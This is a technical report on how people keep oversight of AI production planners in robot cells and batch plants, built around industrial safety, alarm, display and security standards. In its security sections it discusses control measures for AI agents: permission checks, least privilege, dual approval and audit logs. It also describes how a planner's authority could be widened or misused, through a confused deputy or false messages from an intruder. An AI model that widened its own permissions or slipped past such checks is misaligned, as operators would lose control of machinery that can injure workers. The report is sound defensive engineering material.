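Human control begins with the operating mode. KAN's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, a machine safety expert's article on the final draft, reports that robots need at least a manual mode for programming and an automatic mode for running the program. According to the US standards body ANSI, the mode selector should lock in each position and each position should select only one mode, though access codes can replace the key. The draft also allowed only one control station, local or remote, to be active at a time, so someone in an office should not be able to move a robot after an engineer has taken control beside it. The rule should also prevent planning software from moving the robot in that situation, although it seems to have been written for people at control panels.

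A portable control station that can start motion needs an emergency stop and a three-position enabling button. The robot moves only while the operator holds the button in the middle position. It stops if the operator lets go or squeezes hard, because a startled person is likely to do one or the other. Tablets that only display data are exempt, so an operator using one to follow the planner's decisions may have no stop button on it.

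IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by Matthias Umbreit, a member of robotics standards committees, lists the default reliability of several functions in part 2.

| Function | Status | Effect | Default level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Mandatory | Ends all hazardous machine functions | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | Mandatory | Ends the hazardous functions that the protective devices are meant to control | PL d or SIL 2 |
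| Enabling function | Mandatory under certain conditions | Triggers a protective stop | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | Mandatory | Holds the robot to 250 millimetres per second or less | PL d or SIL 2 |

Designers can accept these levels or justify others with a more detailed risk assessment. Umbreit calls the annex that contains them informative, but the standard's contents list marks the annex on safety function performance as normative, meaning that it is required for conformity.

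The emergency stop, which works only if a person notices the danger and reaches the button, has a lower default level than the protective stop, which a light curtain can trigger by itself. The light curtain in the earlier calculation would not meet the default level for a protective stop, because it has 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour and SIL 2 requires fewer than 10⁻⁶. The older rules relied more on people. DGUV's *Industrial robots*, guidance from Germany's accident insurers on an earlier edition, notes that a plant could leave the 250-millimetre limit unmonitored and rely on the enabling switch alone if the risk assessment allowed it.

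The new edition adds a normal stop for occasions such as the end of a shift. It should bring the robot to rest safely, for example without dropping its load, and give staff less reason to misuse the emergency stop. Stopping a robot does not always remove its energy. An arm that loses power can sink under its own weight, and KAN mentions requirements for holding the arm in position and securing it once the power is off. Part 2 also covers moving the robot without drive power.

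After a protective stop, a robot in a conventional cell usually stays still even when the worker has stepped back. Someone checks that the area is empty, presses a reset button and then gives a separate command to start. Part 2 has clauses on restart interlocks, reset and unexpected start-up. A planner should have no access to the reset, which exists to ensure that a person looks into the cell. Replanning during the stop creates a less obvious problem, because a worker who saw the robot stop on its way to the drill will expect it to continue there, but the new plan may send it to the milling machine.

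In all of these provisions, human oversight means authority over motion and energy. People decide when the robot may move, how fast, from which control station and when it must stop. The cell operator can halt a transfer to the milling machine at any moment, but these functions give the operator no say in the decision to mill.

The transparency provisions are similarly concrete. Part 2 has clauses on status indicators, warning devices, markings and signs, and it lists intended use, operating modes, remote interventions, emergencies and manual loading stations among the subjects for the instruction handbook. The worker could learn from the handbook that the robot may come to the milling machine, but a lamp that signals automatic mode cannot show where the robot will go next.

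Part 2's contents list does not mention AI, machine learning or planning. According to KAN, the final drafts did not support the EU's new requirements on self-developing AI in safety functions. That gap hardly affects a planner outside the safety system, whose robot has to meet the standard anyway. The definition of a robot application causes more difficulty because it makes the task program part of the machine, so one could argue that a planner that writes a new program has changed the machine. The argument is weaker if the planner only reorders existing, tested transfers, as in the example cell, but the definition does not settle it.

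### Machine learning and the limits of a machine

ISO/TR 22100-5, *Safety of machinery* (ISO, 2021), is a short Technical Report that directly addresses AI and machinery risk assessment. It gives guidance on machine learning in machines designed to act within specific limits. It excludes AI in safety systems and machines designed to act beyond those limits with unpredictable effects.

One of its examples is a laser cutter that removes finished parts from a metal sheet with over 2,500 suction cups and 180 pins. If a part jams, the machine tries again in a different way, and what it learns can be passed on to other machines of the same type. Each attempt is unpredictable, but guards keep people away from the cutting table, so the learning adds no hazard and the manufacturer needs no extra safety measures.

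The other main example is a driverless AI vehicle that chooses its own route and speed in areas where people work. The report applies the ISO 12100 steps to this vehicle and to a conventional one, which follows set routes at a set speed, mostly behind guards. For the AI vehicle, the manufacturer can specify only a boundary and a range of speeds. Where it will meet people inside that boundary is undetermined, and its brake wear is harder to predict. The risk assessment must also cover risks such as sudden changes of direction and driving with too little clearance. Sensors replace the guards and slow, divert or stop the vehicle. Their detection field adapts to its speed, and a speed limit can keep a collision from causing harm.

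The report concludes that ISO 12100 can deal completely with the risks of AI as long as the manufacturer specifies the intended use and the boundaries. This is close to circular, because it means the method works for AI that stays within limits the method has already covered. The difficult part is drawing the boundary. A vehicle's boundary can be a line on the floor and a top speed, but a planner's also has to include combinations of what the robot does, what people do and possibly what happened before.

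An explicit-model planner need not learn, so the report does not strictly apply to it, but the comparison is still useful. The cell resembles the laser cutter while the robot moves only behind its fence, and the planner then needs no restrictions. When the robot goes to the hand-loaded milling machine, the cell is more like the vehicle among people.

### The replanned route to the milling machine

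When the drill fails and the planner chooses the milling machine, someone has to know whether the risk assessment covered a robot delivery while a worker loads that machine. The assessors may have assessed both tasks correctly without considering them together. For example, they may have accepted robot deliveries for a night shift with nobody present, and manual loading for a day shift when the robot served only the drill.

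The combination can also add requirements. According to The Robot Report, the new edition treats the whole system as a collaborative application when an operator and a robot share a space. If the planner's choice of route created such a shared space, a cell designed around a fence would then need one of the safety functions for collaborative applications.

Speed and separation monitoring, one of these functions, slows or stops the robot before a person comes too close. The robot arm in the earlier braking example needs 0.25 metres to stop from 1 metre per second. If it takes 0.1 seconds to react, it travels another 0.1 metres before braking, and the whole stop takes 0.6 seconds. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.96 metres in that time. By this simplified calculation, the robot and the person must be at least 0.1 + 0.25 + 0.96 = 1.31 metres apart when the stop begins,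 before any allowance for sensor error. At the reduced speed of 0.25 metres per second, the minimum distance is about 0.4 metres.

A worker with both hands in the milling machine is closer than that to where the robot has to put the housing. The robot will wait until the worker leaves, so the planner's estimate of 17 minutes is wrong unless the milling machine is free. The planner omits the worker from both its time estimate and its description of the hazard.

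Another option, power and force limiting, permits contact below set limits on pressure and force. IBF Solutions distinguishes contact that pushes a person away from contact that clamps a body part, and notes that the pressure limits matter most for sharp edges. Here, a hand could be caught between a metal housing and a machine table, so power and force limiting is a poor choice unless the housing has no sharp edges and the robot moves very gently. The standard does not cover hazards from processing the material, such as flying chips, so the assessors need other standards for the milling.

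### Three ways to deal with unassessed combinations

The plant could assess in advance every combination that the planner can reach. The robot has 20 possible transfers between its five places. If the worker can be loading the milling machine, clearing chips from it, refilling the raw stock or away from the cell, there are 20 × 4 = 80 combinations, and in 24 of them the robot and the worker are at the same place. A team can work through 80 combinations, but the previous transfer can matter too, because a housing fresh from milling may be sharp and covered in coolant. Each transfer can be followed by four others, which makes 80 pairs of transfers and 320 combinations with the worker's four situations. Sequences of three transfers give 1,280 combinations.

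Assessors can shorten the list by judging the worst case of each group, for example by assuming that every housing is sharp and every transfer runs at full speed. ISO's vehicle example similarly sets a maximum speed without specifying the actual speed. Even then, listing all the planner's commands does not identify every hazard. Part 2 of ISO 10218 states that robot applications are too varied for anyone to list every significant hazard in advance.

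The second remedy restricts the planner to the assessed range. The strongest version uses a mechanical limit or the robot's safety controller to keep the arm from reaching the milling machine, whatever the plan. This doesn't depend on the planner being correct but, like the strict safety cage described earlier, it stops production whenever the drill breaks. A better compromise is to permit the transfer only while an interlocked door keeps the worker out. If the plant relies on that condition for safety, the interlock is a safety function and needs a performance level. A rule in the planner's own model is easier to write and helps avoid plans that leave the robot waiting at a locked door, but it is a weaker barrier because an error in the model could remove the rule unnoticed.

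The third is to reassess before the robot carries out a new plan. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery*, practical guidance on ISO 12100, notes that the method also suits existing machinery, for instance when someone modifies it. A proper reassessment takes time and needs people who know the cell. If it takes two hours, it gains nothing when the drill is back after one and a half, but a six-hour repair leaves four hours for milling, enough for about 14 housings at 17 minutes each. Looking at the new plan for a minute and pressing "accept" is not a reassessment, because estimating the risk requires knowing the safeguards at the milling machine and how often people stand there.

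For a cell this small, the best solution is to assess all 80 combinations and restrict the planner to the acceptable ones. Production can then continue when the drill fails, without anyone having to make a hurried judgement. Reassessment is still necessary when the plant adds a machine or changes how people work, and it is then more the responsibility of those who run the cell than of those who designed it. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a US industry association introduced a standard on users' responsibilities in the daily operation of mobile robots. The standard does not cover the fixed robot in the example.

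### Withdrawing permission during a transfer

Restricting the planner in advance does not help an operator who accepts a plan and then changes their mind while the robot is moving. Abhinandan Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, discusses what a robot should do when someone withdraws its authorisation mid-task. The article is trade magazine advice, but it covers a situation that stop functions only partly address. Withdrawn authority differs from a fault or a hazard because the robot may no longer have permission to finish an action that is safe.

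Gill-Lakhowal warns that stopping midway can create risks of its own, and wants plants to define approved exit states. In the cell, a robot that has just picked up the housing can put it back. If it is halfway across, it might continue to a parking position outside the worker's reach. If the gripper is already inside the milling machine, the safest course may be to set the housing down and retreat, even though this completes the delivery that the operator wanted to prevent. The protective stop still has priority if the worker's hand is in the way.

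Some of these exits may already exist in a plant's safety functions or in the standard machine states that its controllers use, but Gill-Lakhowal advises engineers to verify that they cover every case. The proposed test is to withdraw authorisation at random moments and check whether the robot's action matches the approved exit. Engineers should also document who approved each exit, what authority the robot had throughout the action and how quickly the withdrawal reaches the actuator. That speed could determine how they build the cell. The mining assistant described earlier needed at least 70 seconds to handle a query, while a transfer in the cell takes 60 seconds. If the withdrawal signal had to pass through a planner that slow, the housing would already be in the milling machine when the signal reached the robot, so it has to go straight to the robot's controller.

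## Process and batch plants: recipes, alarms and operator displays

Batch plants make a product in separate quantities, such as one tank of paint at a time, and software has run the sequence of steps in many of them for decades. This software usually follows the model in IEC 61512, which engineers often call by its American number, ISA-88. Of the existing standards, it comes closest to describing what an AI planner does. Related standards cover alarms (IEC 62682), operator displays (IEC 63303) and the systems that shut a process down when it becomes dangerous (IEC 61511).

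The example cell makes separate metal parts, which IEC 61512 treats as a different type of manufacturing from batch production. But suppose the plant also has a heated tank beside the cell, where it mixes water, detergent and a flammable solvent into cleaning solution for the cell's washer, which makes the tank a small batch plant.

### Recipes and equipment

IEC's *Batch control* (2026), the second edition of part 1 of IEC 61512, replaced the 1997 edition. It separates the recipe, which describes how to make the product, from equipment control, the code that opens valves and starts pumps. Staff can then write a new recipe from functions the equipment already has, without changing that code. One aim is to make this easy enough to do without a control systems engineer.

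There are four types of recipe. SIST's *Batch control* (2001), the Slovenian adoption of the 1997 edition, defines a general recipe as one that depends on neither the site nor the equipment. A site recipe adapts the general recipe to one location, and a master recipe takes account of what the equipment can do. A control recipe defines the manufacture of a single batch, and IEC's *Batch control* (2024), the draft of the new edition, repeats this definition. Under the 1997 edition, companies could leave out the general and site recipes but not the master or control recipe.

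Within a recipe, the procedure is the overall strategy for making a batch. It consists of unit procedures, each for one major piece of equipment, such as a tank. Unit procedures consist of operations, and operations consist of phases, the smallest steps. PLC Academy's *ISA-88 (S88) Batch Control Explained* gives the example of a mixing operation that adds water, adds the other ingredients, heats the tank to 55 degrees and holds it there for 120 minutes. If each of these actions is a phase in the recipe, it links to a phase in the equipment's own code, which carries out the action.

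This arrangement suits a planner well because engineers can test every phase before the planner uses it. A planner that can only combine existing phases cannot create a new way of opening a valve, but it may put the phases in a bad order. Engineers therefore also have to assess combinations, such as adding solvent to a hot tank, as they do with the robot's transfers.

### Modes, holds and aborts

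In automatic mode, the sequence moves on as soon as the conditions for the next step are met. In semi-automatic mode, it waits for the operator, and in manual mode, the operator decides which step comes next. IEC presents these modes as examples, and products differ. According to Rockwell Automation's *Perform semi-auto processing*, the active step finishes and the batch pauses until the operator gives a "resume" command. The software described in AVEVA's *Semi-Automatic Phases* (2017) stops before each phase, and the operator can run the phase or skip it. Skipping gives the operator some control over which phases run, as well as when.

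Semi-automatic mode resembles a planner that needs approval, except that the operator approves one step at a time instead of the whole plan. An operator who sees only that the next step is "heat the tank" may approve it without knowing that the plan adds solvent two steps later. An operator who approved the whole plan an hour ago may not notice that conditions have changed. A plant could combine the two by having the operator approve the plan at the start and pausing before the few steps that are hard to reverse.

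Each phase also has a state. E Tech Group's *part 3 of 3 understanding s88 states* describes a typical set, in which a phase starts idle and then runs. A hold command takes it through "holding" to "held", from which it can restart. An abort command takes it through "aborting" to "aborted", which is final. Engineers write the logic for these transitions in advance. For the tank, holding might mean switching off the heater while the stirrer keeps turning.

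A planner must also be able to plan from these states. If a pump fails when the tank is half full and at 40 degrees, the planner cannot simply restart the recipe. It also has to wait until the equipment reports the new state. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent wrote recipes for a real machine that coats mirrors with thin layers. The machine's interface confirmed an abort immediately, but the shutdown took about 30 seconds, and a dialog box on the operator's screen could stall it until someone closed the box. A planner therefore could not treat the confirmation as proof of a safe state.

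### What a planner would take over

A planner can write anything from a single temperature to a complete recipe, and the natural place for human approval moves accordingly.

| The planner decides | Part of the batch model | What people can approve in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Temperatures, times and amounts | Formula | The sequence and the permitted range of each value |
| Which of several suitable machines to use | Allocation of equipment | The master recipe and the list of suitable machines |
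| The order of steps for one batch | Procedure of the control recipe | The available phases and the rules for combining them |
| A new standard way to make a product | Procedure of the master recipe | Only the phases and rules, so someone should review the finished recipe |

*Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) gives reinforcement learning, in which software improves its choices through trial and reward, the most limited role. Experts write the recipe, and the software sets its parameters and those of the simple controllers below it. The sequence stays the same, so an operator can still read it. Penkov and colleagues used an agent that wrote complete recipes, although people had specified the materials, the number of layers and their dimensions.

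The wording of a recipe can determine whether moving work to another machine requires a different recipe. Suppose the cell in the drill failure example used the batch model, and its master recipe contained the step "make holes" with two suitable machines. Sending the housing to the milling machine would then allocate equipment within an approved recipe. If the master recipe said "drill holes", the same transfer would need a different recipe. The worker at the milling machine faces the same danger in both cases, so approving the recipe cannot replace the risk assessment.

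In a conventional plant, people can approve a master recipe once and then run many batches from it. If a planner composes a sequence for each order, there is no fixed sequence to approve. People can either approve every control recipe, and so each plan, or approve the steps and rules the planner uses.

A recipe's header identifies its source, version, creator and date of issue. A plant could use the header to record the planner's software version and who accepted the plan, which would help an investigator. The definitions in SIST's text do not mention the reasons for the order of the steps.

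### Alarms and the operator's response

IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), the current edition of IEC 62682, covers all alarms that reach operators through the control system, including those from safety systems. IEC's *Human machine interfaces for process automation systems* (2024), the display standard IEC 63303, repeats that standard's definition of an alarm as an indication of an equipment malfunction, process deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response", so a signal that needs no response is not an alarm.

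If the drill fails and the operator has to approve a new plan, the failure requires a response and so qualifies as an alarm. If the planner replans by itself, the operator has nothing to do, and the same failure may only be recorded in an event log. This reading has the odd result that the alarm standard requires fewer alerts to operators when a plant's planner is more independent. The system can still notify them, and should if the new route brings the robot near a person.

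The standard organises alarm management as a life cycle. The first step is to write an alarm philosophy, which covers responsibilities, priorities and design principles. Engineers then identify possible alarms. In the next step, called rationalisation, they remove the alarms they cannot justify and set a threshold and priority for each of the rest. Detailed design, implementation, operation and maintenance follow, with provisions for training, testing and written response procedures. Monitoring, audits and management of change continue throughout.

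The justification explains why an alarm exists, and the response procedure explains how to respond. For the tank, the justification might be "the solvent could ignite above 75 degrees", and the response might be "switch off the heater and open the cooling valve". An operator who knows both has a better explanation of the alarm than most AI systems give of their decisions. But engineers write this explanation once for each alarm, so it cannot explain why a planner chose a particular sequence on a given day.

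Alarms also need an allowable response time. Suppose the tank's temperature controller fails and the contents heat up by 1 degree a minute. If the alarm sounds at 60 degrees and the contents become dangerous at 75, there are 15 minutes for the operator to notice the alarm, find the cause and act, and for the cooling to take effect. If all this takes 10 minutes, the alarm is useful.

The standard's performance measures include the average alarm rate. If each alarm takes an operator five minutes, 12 alarms an hour take up all of the operator's time. If a planner also requests approval for six plans an hour, and each approval takes one minute, the operator has 54 minutes left, enough for only 10 alarms. Anyone who counts alarms but not approval requests will overestimate how much time the operator has.

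In batch processes, a reading that is normal in one step can be abnormal in another. A temperature of 55 degrees is normal while the tank is mixing but may be a fault when the tank should be empty. IEC 62682 covers alarms that depend on the state of the plant and has a separate clause on batch processes. If a planner reorders the steps, the alarm logic has to follow the order in which they run, or the operator will get false alarms and may miss real ones.

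### Displays and the reasons for automatic actions

IEC 63303 gives requirements and recommendations for any controlled process that people operate through a screen. They cover the design, use and maintenance of displays, including a four-level display hierarchy, navigation, data entry, error prevention and user training. They also cover response times, such as how long a display takes to appear after an operator calls it up. One purpose is to help people detect, diagnose and respond to abnormal situations.

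Situation awareness is the most relevant idea for a planner. IEC defines it as the operator's perception and understanding of current process conditions and ability to predict future states. In a plant with a planner, the future state depends on the plan, and an operator who cannot see the next steps can hardly predict where the robot will go. The definition is therefore a good argument for displaying the plan.

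The argument for displaying reasons is weaker here, because an operator can predict a transfer to the milling machine from a list of steps alone. The reason helps the operator predict the next change of plan. If the screen shows that the drill is overheating, the operator can expect the robot to return to it once it has cooled, but if the drill is broken, the operator can expect the robot to keep using the milling machine until the drill is repaired.

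The contents list of IEC 63303 has no heading for the reasons behind automatic actions. The closest entries are sample displays of control logic and of a procedure, both in an informative annex. IEC 62682 requires justification for alarms, not for the control system's actions. A supplier could therefore probably satisfy both standards with a screen that shows the new route but not the reason for it.

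A planner often comes from a different supplier than the control system and has its own screens. When equipment has displays that do not follow the plant's design philosophy, IEC recommends a formal assessment of the differences, which should consider human factors and the tasks people perform, and determine whether any remedies are necessary. For example, if red means "fault" on the main display and "robot moving" on the planner's, assessors should find this conflict before operators encounter it.

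### The operator's response as a protection layer

Process plants have several layers of protection. The ordinary controls keep the process within its limits, and if they fail, an alarm gives the operator a chance to intervene. If the operator doesn't correct the problem, a separate system, called a safety instrumented system, shuts the process down. An operator who prevents a shutdown also saves money. exida's *Saved by the Bell* (2009) notes that a shutdown can cost an oil refinery more than $1 million an hour in lost production.

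*Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* explains how HSE, the UK regulator, interprets IEC 61511, and inspectors use it at major hazard sites. An alarm that protects against a major accident needs a sensor, a signal to the operator, a manual response by the operator, and equipment that puts the response into effect. Plants can credit such an alarm with reducing the risk by a factor of up to 10. If a plant claims a larger reduction, HSE classifies the alarm and the operator's response as a safety instrumented system. IEC 61511 allows an operator to be part of such a system, but stricter rules then apply.

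AIChE's *Using Alarms As a Layer of Protection* (2012) states that a valid protection layer must be specific, auditable, independent and dependable. The dependability of an operator's response depends on the time available, training and other human factors. AIChE's *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that companies disagree on how much credit to give this response, with some allowing none and others allowing a factor of up to 100.

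In an example with invented figures, the tank's temperature controller fails once in 10 years, and the plant accepts one fire in 2,000 years. A factor of 10 means the operator fails to prevent one overheating in ten.

- Without credit for the operator, the shutdown system faces 0.1 demands a year and may fail on at most 0.0005 / 0.1 = 0.005 of them, which requires SIL 2.
- With credit, it faces 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 demands a year and may fail on 0.0005 / 0.01 = 0.05 of them, which requires only SIL 1.

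Plants have a strong incentive to claim the credit because it lowers the required SIL by one. Logerot, in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, asks whether plants do enough to ensure that the response has a 90% chance of success. Someone may have disabled or suppressed the alarm, or the operator may do the wrong thing. Sometimes two people have to respond correctly. If each independently succeeds 90% of the time, both succeed in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. The risk then falls only by a factor of about 5, and the shutdown system faces 0.019 demands a year, almost twice as many as planned.

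A planner can invalidate the credit for the operator's response without changing the alarm. Suppose it adds a second heater to shorten a batch, and the tank now heats up by 2 degrees a minute when the controller fails. The operator has 7.5 minutes to respond instead of 15, but still needs 10. The plant can no longer count on the operator, so the SIL 1 shutdown system faces 0.1 demands a year. With a failure probability of 0.05, that means a fire once in 200 years, ten times as often as the plant accepted.

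If the planner reacts to the overheating automatically, the response may well be faster, but it is no longer an operator's response in HSE's sense, and the plant needs another basis for any credit. Requiring the operator's approval creates a different problem. According to *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, the person who responds must not be the person who caused the initiating event. An operator who approved the plan that led to the overheating has arguably helped to cause it, and may also be slow to doubt that plan. The safest solution is to claim no credit for an operator's response to hazards that a plan they approved can cause.

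### Is every new plan a change to the plant?

Management of change is the procedure by which a plant assesses and approves a modification before making it. IEC 61511 requires this procedure for safety instrumented systems, so it clearly covers raising the temperature at which the tank shuts down. A new production plan does not change the shutdown system, but it can invalidate the assumptions behind that system, as the second heater does. IEC 63303 includes some requirements for managing changes to displays but leaves the procedure to the plant.

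Treating every new plan as a change that needs approval could create more reviews than staff can do properly. There is a safety reason to require approval, because nobody has reviewed the new sequence and the order of steps in a chemical process can decide whether a mixture is harmless. But if a planner replans 20 times in an eight-hour shift and a proper review takes half an hour, the reviews take 10 hours. Staff would soon approve plans without reading them. Batch plants do not require separate approval for each batch's control recipe either, because one approved master recipe can cover many of them.

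The alternative is to approve the planner and its assessed range, so that the approval covers every plan within that range. This reading follows the logic of the master recipe and is the better one, but only if something reliably keeps the planner within the range. Penkov and colleagues used such limits. The control software checked every command against the agent's permissions, and the hardware interlocks applied to the agent as they did to human operators. A person also had to authorise a new pair of coating materials, but this rule was in written instructions that the operator applied, so the machine would not have enforced it.

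*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) examines how well automatic checks can work. In a simulated chemical plant with 22 alarms and 11 independent safety functions, language-model agents responded to 20 fault scenarios by, for example, starting a standby pump. The agents could not bypass the safety functions. Without the agents, 18 scenarios ended in a plant stop. With agents whose actions were checked automatically, the number of stops fell to between 5 and 8 for three of the four language models.

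The fourth and smallest model had 13 stops without any check. Fixed rules, which tested whether the evidence supported an action and whether the agent had permission to take it, reduced the number to 7. When a language model judged the actions instead, the number rose to 15. A plant that relies on the assessed range should therefore prefer fixed rules, at least with a weak planner. These figures measure lost production in a simulation, not injuries, and Vyas and Mercangöz point out that a permissible action can still be wrong for the current state of the process.

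A permitted recipe can still produce a poor product. The first mirror that Penkov and colleagues scored missed its target layer spacing by 20%, although its recipe was valid. Two rounds of measurement and correction reduced the difference to 0.79%. A failed mirror wastes only time and material, but a failed first batch may be unacceptable in a chemical plant.

Approval of a planner also has to end when the planner changes. During their project, Penkov and colleagues replaced the agent's language model with a newer one and amended its instructions seven times, recording what prompted each amendment. If a plant approved the planner instead of its plans, each of these changes would have to end that approval. The following division seems workable for the cell and its tank.

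| Event | New approval through management of change |
|---|---|
| The planner uses the milling route, which the assessors covered | No |
| The planner proposes tested steps in an order outside the assessed range | Yes, before the plan runs |
| An engineer adds a second heater to the planner's model | Yes, including a check of alarm response times |
| The supplier replaces the planner's language model | Yes, because earlier test results may no longer apply |
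| Plans trigger the shutdown system more often than the assessors assumed | Yes, even if every single plan is within the range |

A planner that stays within its range will sometimes have no permitted way to keep production going. In four of the *OperAItor* scenarios, all involving a loss of cooling, none of the single actions that Vyas and Mercangöz evaluated could have saved the run. In such cases the plant should shut down, because staff cannot properly assess a new kind of intervention while the pressure is rising.

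## Control system security: IEC 62443 and government guidance on AI

Approving a planner for an assessed range is only useful if neither the planner nor an intruder can widen that range. This depends largely on access rights in the control system, which are a main subject of the security series IEC 62443. Part 3-3 of the series, IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), sets requirements for complete control systems. Its contents list does not mention AI or planning, but several of its requirements affect human oversight by governing who may give which command. *Standards Landscape, Ongoing Activities & Strategy* (Belliardi, 2026) lists a second edition as in progress.

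### Security levels and what they require

Part 3-3 divides its requirements into seven areas, including identification, use control and system integrity, and assigns them to four security levels, with level 4 the strictest. These levels grade protection against misuse and attack, which SILs do not, so a SIL 2 light curtain may still be easy to tamper with.

The plant owner sets a target level for each zone after a risk assessment. The level can also differ between the seven areas. The owner of the example cell might choose level 4 for use control, because a wrong command can injure someone, and level 2 for confidentiality.

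| What the control system must be able to do | From level |
|---|---|
| Identify human users | 1 (each person individually from level 2) |
| Identify software and devices | 2 (each one individually from level 3) |
| Enforce users' authorisations | 1 (for all users, including software, from level 2) |
| Assign permissions to roles | 2 |
| Let a supervisor override a person's authorisations | 3 |
| Demand dual approval for actions that could seriously affect the process | 4 |
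| Keep audit records of security-related events | 1 (in one central record from level 3) |
| Prove that a particular person took an action (non-repudiation) | 3 (also for software and devices from level 4) |
| Put outputs into a predetermined state during an attack | 1 |

These requirements cover what a system can do, and the owner decides how to use it. For example, a level 4 system must offer dual approval, but a plant could buy one and never switch the function on. The owner of a level 2 plant can still ask for dual approval in the purchase contract if the risk assessment supports it.

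*IEC 62443 FR*, documentation for the control software WinCC OA, marks both supervisor override and dual approval as "Fail" under the part of the series that covers single components. A system can still use the product, because part 3-3 lets designers make up for a missing function elsewhere in the system if they document how. The ISASecure certification scheme tests complete systems against all the requirements of part 3-3.

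"Supervisor override" lets a supervisor override a human user's current authorisations for a set time or sequence of events. In the cell, a supervisor might use it to let an operator move the robot manually for ten minutes while the engineer who normally does so is away. The power to reject a planner's plan or stop a transfer is an ordinary permission, not a supervisor override, and the plant can give it to operators at any level.

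### The planner's identity and rights

Security level 2 allows the planner to share an identity with the scheduling software, but level 3 does not. If they shared one, an investigator could not tell which of the two had sent the robot to the milling machine, so the planner should have its own account.

The planner's rights should follow the principle of least privilege, under which each user has only the rights its task requires. The planner needs to read the machines' state and order transfers within the assessed range, but not to change its own rights, its model of the cell, the safety controller's program or the audit records.

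*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives some of the most detailed advice on such accounts. Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance mainly concerns agents built on language models in office IT, but much of it applies to any planner. It warns about systems that check an agent's permissions only at start-up, since an attacker can exploit a permission that should have lapsed. In the cell, permission to approach the milling machine depends on whether the interlocked door is keeping the worker out, so the robot's controller has to check that permission before every transfer.

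The guide also describes the "confused deputy", a trusted agent that carries out actions for someone who is not authorized to take them. Suppose an operator is not allowed to raise the temperature of the cleaning tank but can ask the planner to finish a batch sooner. If the planner is allowed to change the temperature, the operator can change it through the planner, and the audit record will show only the planner's account. The plant can prevent this by limiting each request to the rights of the person who makes it and recording the identities of both the person and the planner.

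Role-based rights also assume that a user's role is fairly stable, but Belliardi points out that autonomous agents can change roles. If the same software plans production in the morning and diagnoses faults in the afternoon, it should have a separate account for each task so that it doesn't hold both sets of rights all day.

### Commands that need a second approver

Dual approval suits rare commands with serious and lasting effects. It would take too much time in routine replanning, as would a formal review of every new plan. Requiring it for an emergency stop would be dangerous, and IEC states that security measures should not be able to disable emergency procedures.

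For the example cell and its tank, the following division seems reasonable.

| Command | Who may give it | Second approver |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the robot | Anyone at the cell, without logging in | None |
| Order a transfer within the assessed range | Planner or operator | None |
| Add a machine or step to the planner's model | Engineer | Another engineer |
| Extend the list of transfers that the robot's controller accepts | Engineer | A member of the risk assessment team |
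| Raise the highest temperature the planner may choose for the tank | Process engineer | The person responsible for the shutdown system |

The last three commands change the assessed range or the planner's information about it, so they also need a management-of-change review. Dual approval cannot replace that review, but it stops one person with a password from skipping it.

A plant should not count the planner's own proposal as one of the two approvals, because then only one person has judged the command. Even approval by two people may provide less protection than expected. If each notices 90% of dangerous changes and they judge independently, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of them. But if the second person accepts half of all changes unread because a colleague has already signed, the share missed rises to 0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 5.5%. Hiding the first person's decision from the second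 would help.

### Who gave the command, and why

An audit record under part 3-3 contains a time, source, category, type, event identifier and result. A record from the morning the drill failed might read "09:14:32, planner, control system event, transfer to milling machine, event 48213, completed". If an operator accepted the plan first, a second record would contain the operator's user account and the time of the approval.

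This establishes who gave the command and when, with some limits. The system is required only from level 3 to be able to prove that a particular operator accepted the plan if the operator later denies it. Such proof is required for the planner only at level 4. Because an emergency stop needs no login, the record may show that someone pressed the button but not who.

The reason for the command is missing. The planner could have sent the housing to the milling machine because

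- the drill had failed;
- an engineer had changed the planner's goal, and milling now scored better;
- an intruder had sent the planner a false message that the drill was out of order.

The entry for event 48213 would be identical in all three cases. A central record helps because an investigator can check it for a drill fault or a configuration change just before 09:14. But a fault at 09:13 does not prove that the planner acted on it, since a queue at the drill might have led to the same plan. In the third case, the record could contain a convincing drill fault.

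To find the reason, an investigator also needs the planner's goal, its model version, the machine data it received and preferably the alternatives it rejected. If the planner always produces the same plan from the same inputs, an engineer can use the first three to rerun it, then change one input at a time to see which one affected the plan. This may not work for language models. The guide by ASD's ACSC and its partners notes that agents may act differently even when their prompts appear identical, and that their long chains of reasoning produce large, repetitive logs. Belliardi lists support for recording a system's rationale among the missing standards and doubts that auditing autonomous agents will always be possible. Separate AI standards on event logging may close part of this gap.

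### The joint guidance of December 2025

The principles that CISA and its partner agencies published on 3 December 2025 deal with AI directly. Their version history lists only that initial version, and the May 2026 agent guide refers readers to them for AI governance in industrial plants. The principles focus on machine learning, language models and AI agents, but the agencies say plants may also apply them to other logic-based automation, which would include an explicit-model planner.

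The agencies hold that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. They want operators and engineers to take part in decisions, especially on critical operations, because people know the context, can catch the AI's errors and, by taking part, stay in practice for emergencies. Where an AI system actively changes control logic, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state as triggers for a person to step in. In the cell, a person could be required to approve the first transfer to the milling machine after a drill failure, but not the transfers that follow.

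The advice on explainability is weaker. Operators should ask for documentation of how the AI reaches its decisions, and plants should explore interpretable models "where possible". The agencies recommend this because an opaque system is harder to repair and audit, and takes longer to recover after a failure. They also expect some regulations to require a robust trail of AI decisions, though producing one may be difficult. In their example of a system that predicts maintenance needs, the audit trail includes the AI's inputs and outputs as well as the times, which makes it more useful for explaining a plan than the record in part 3-3.

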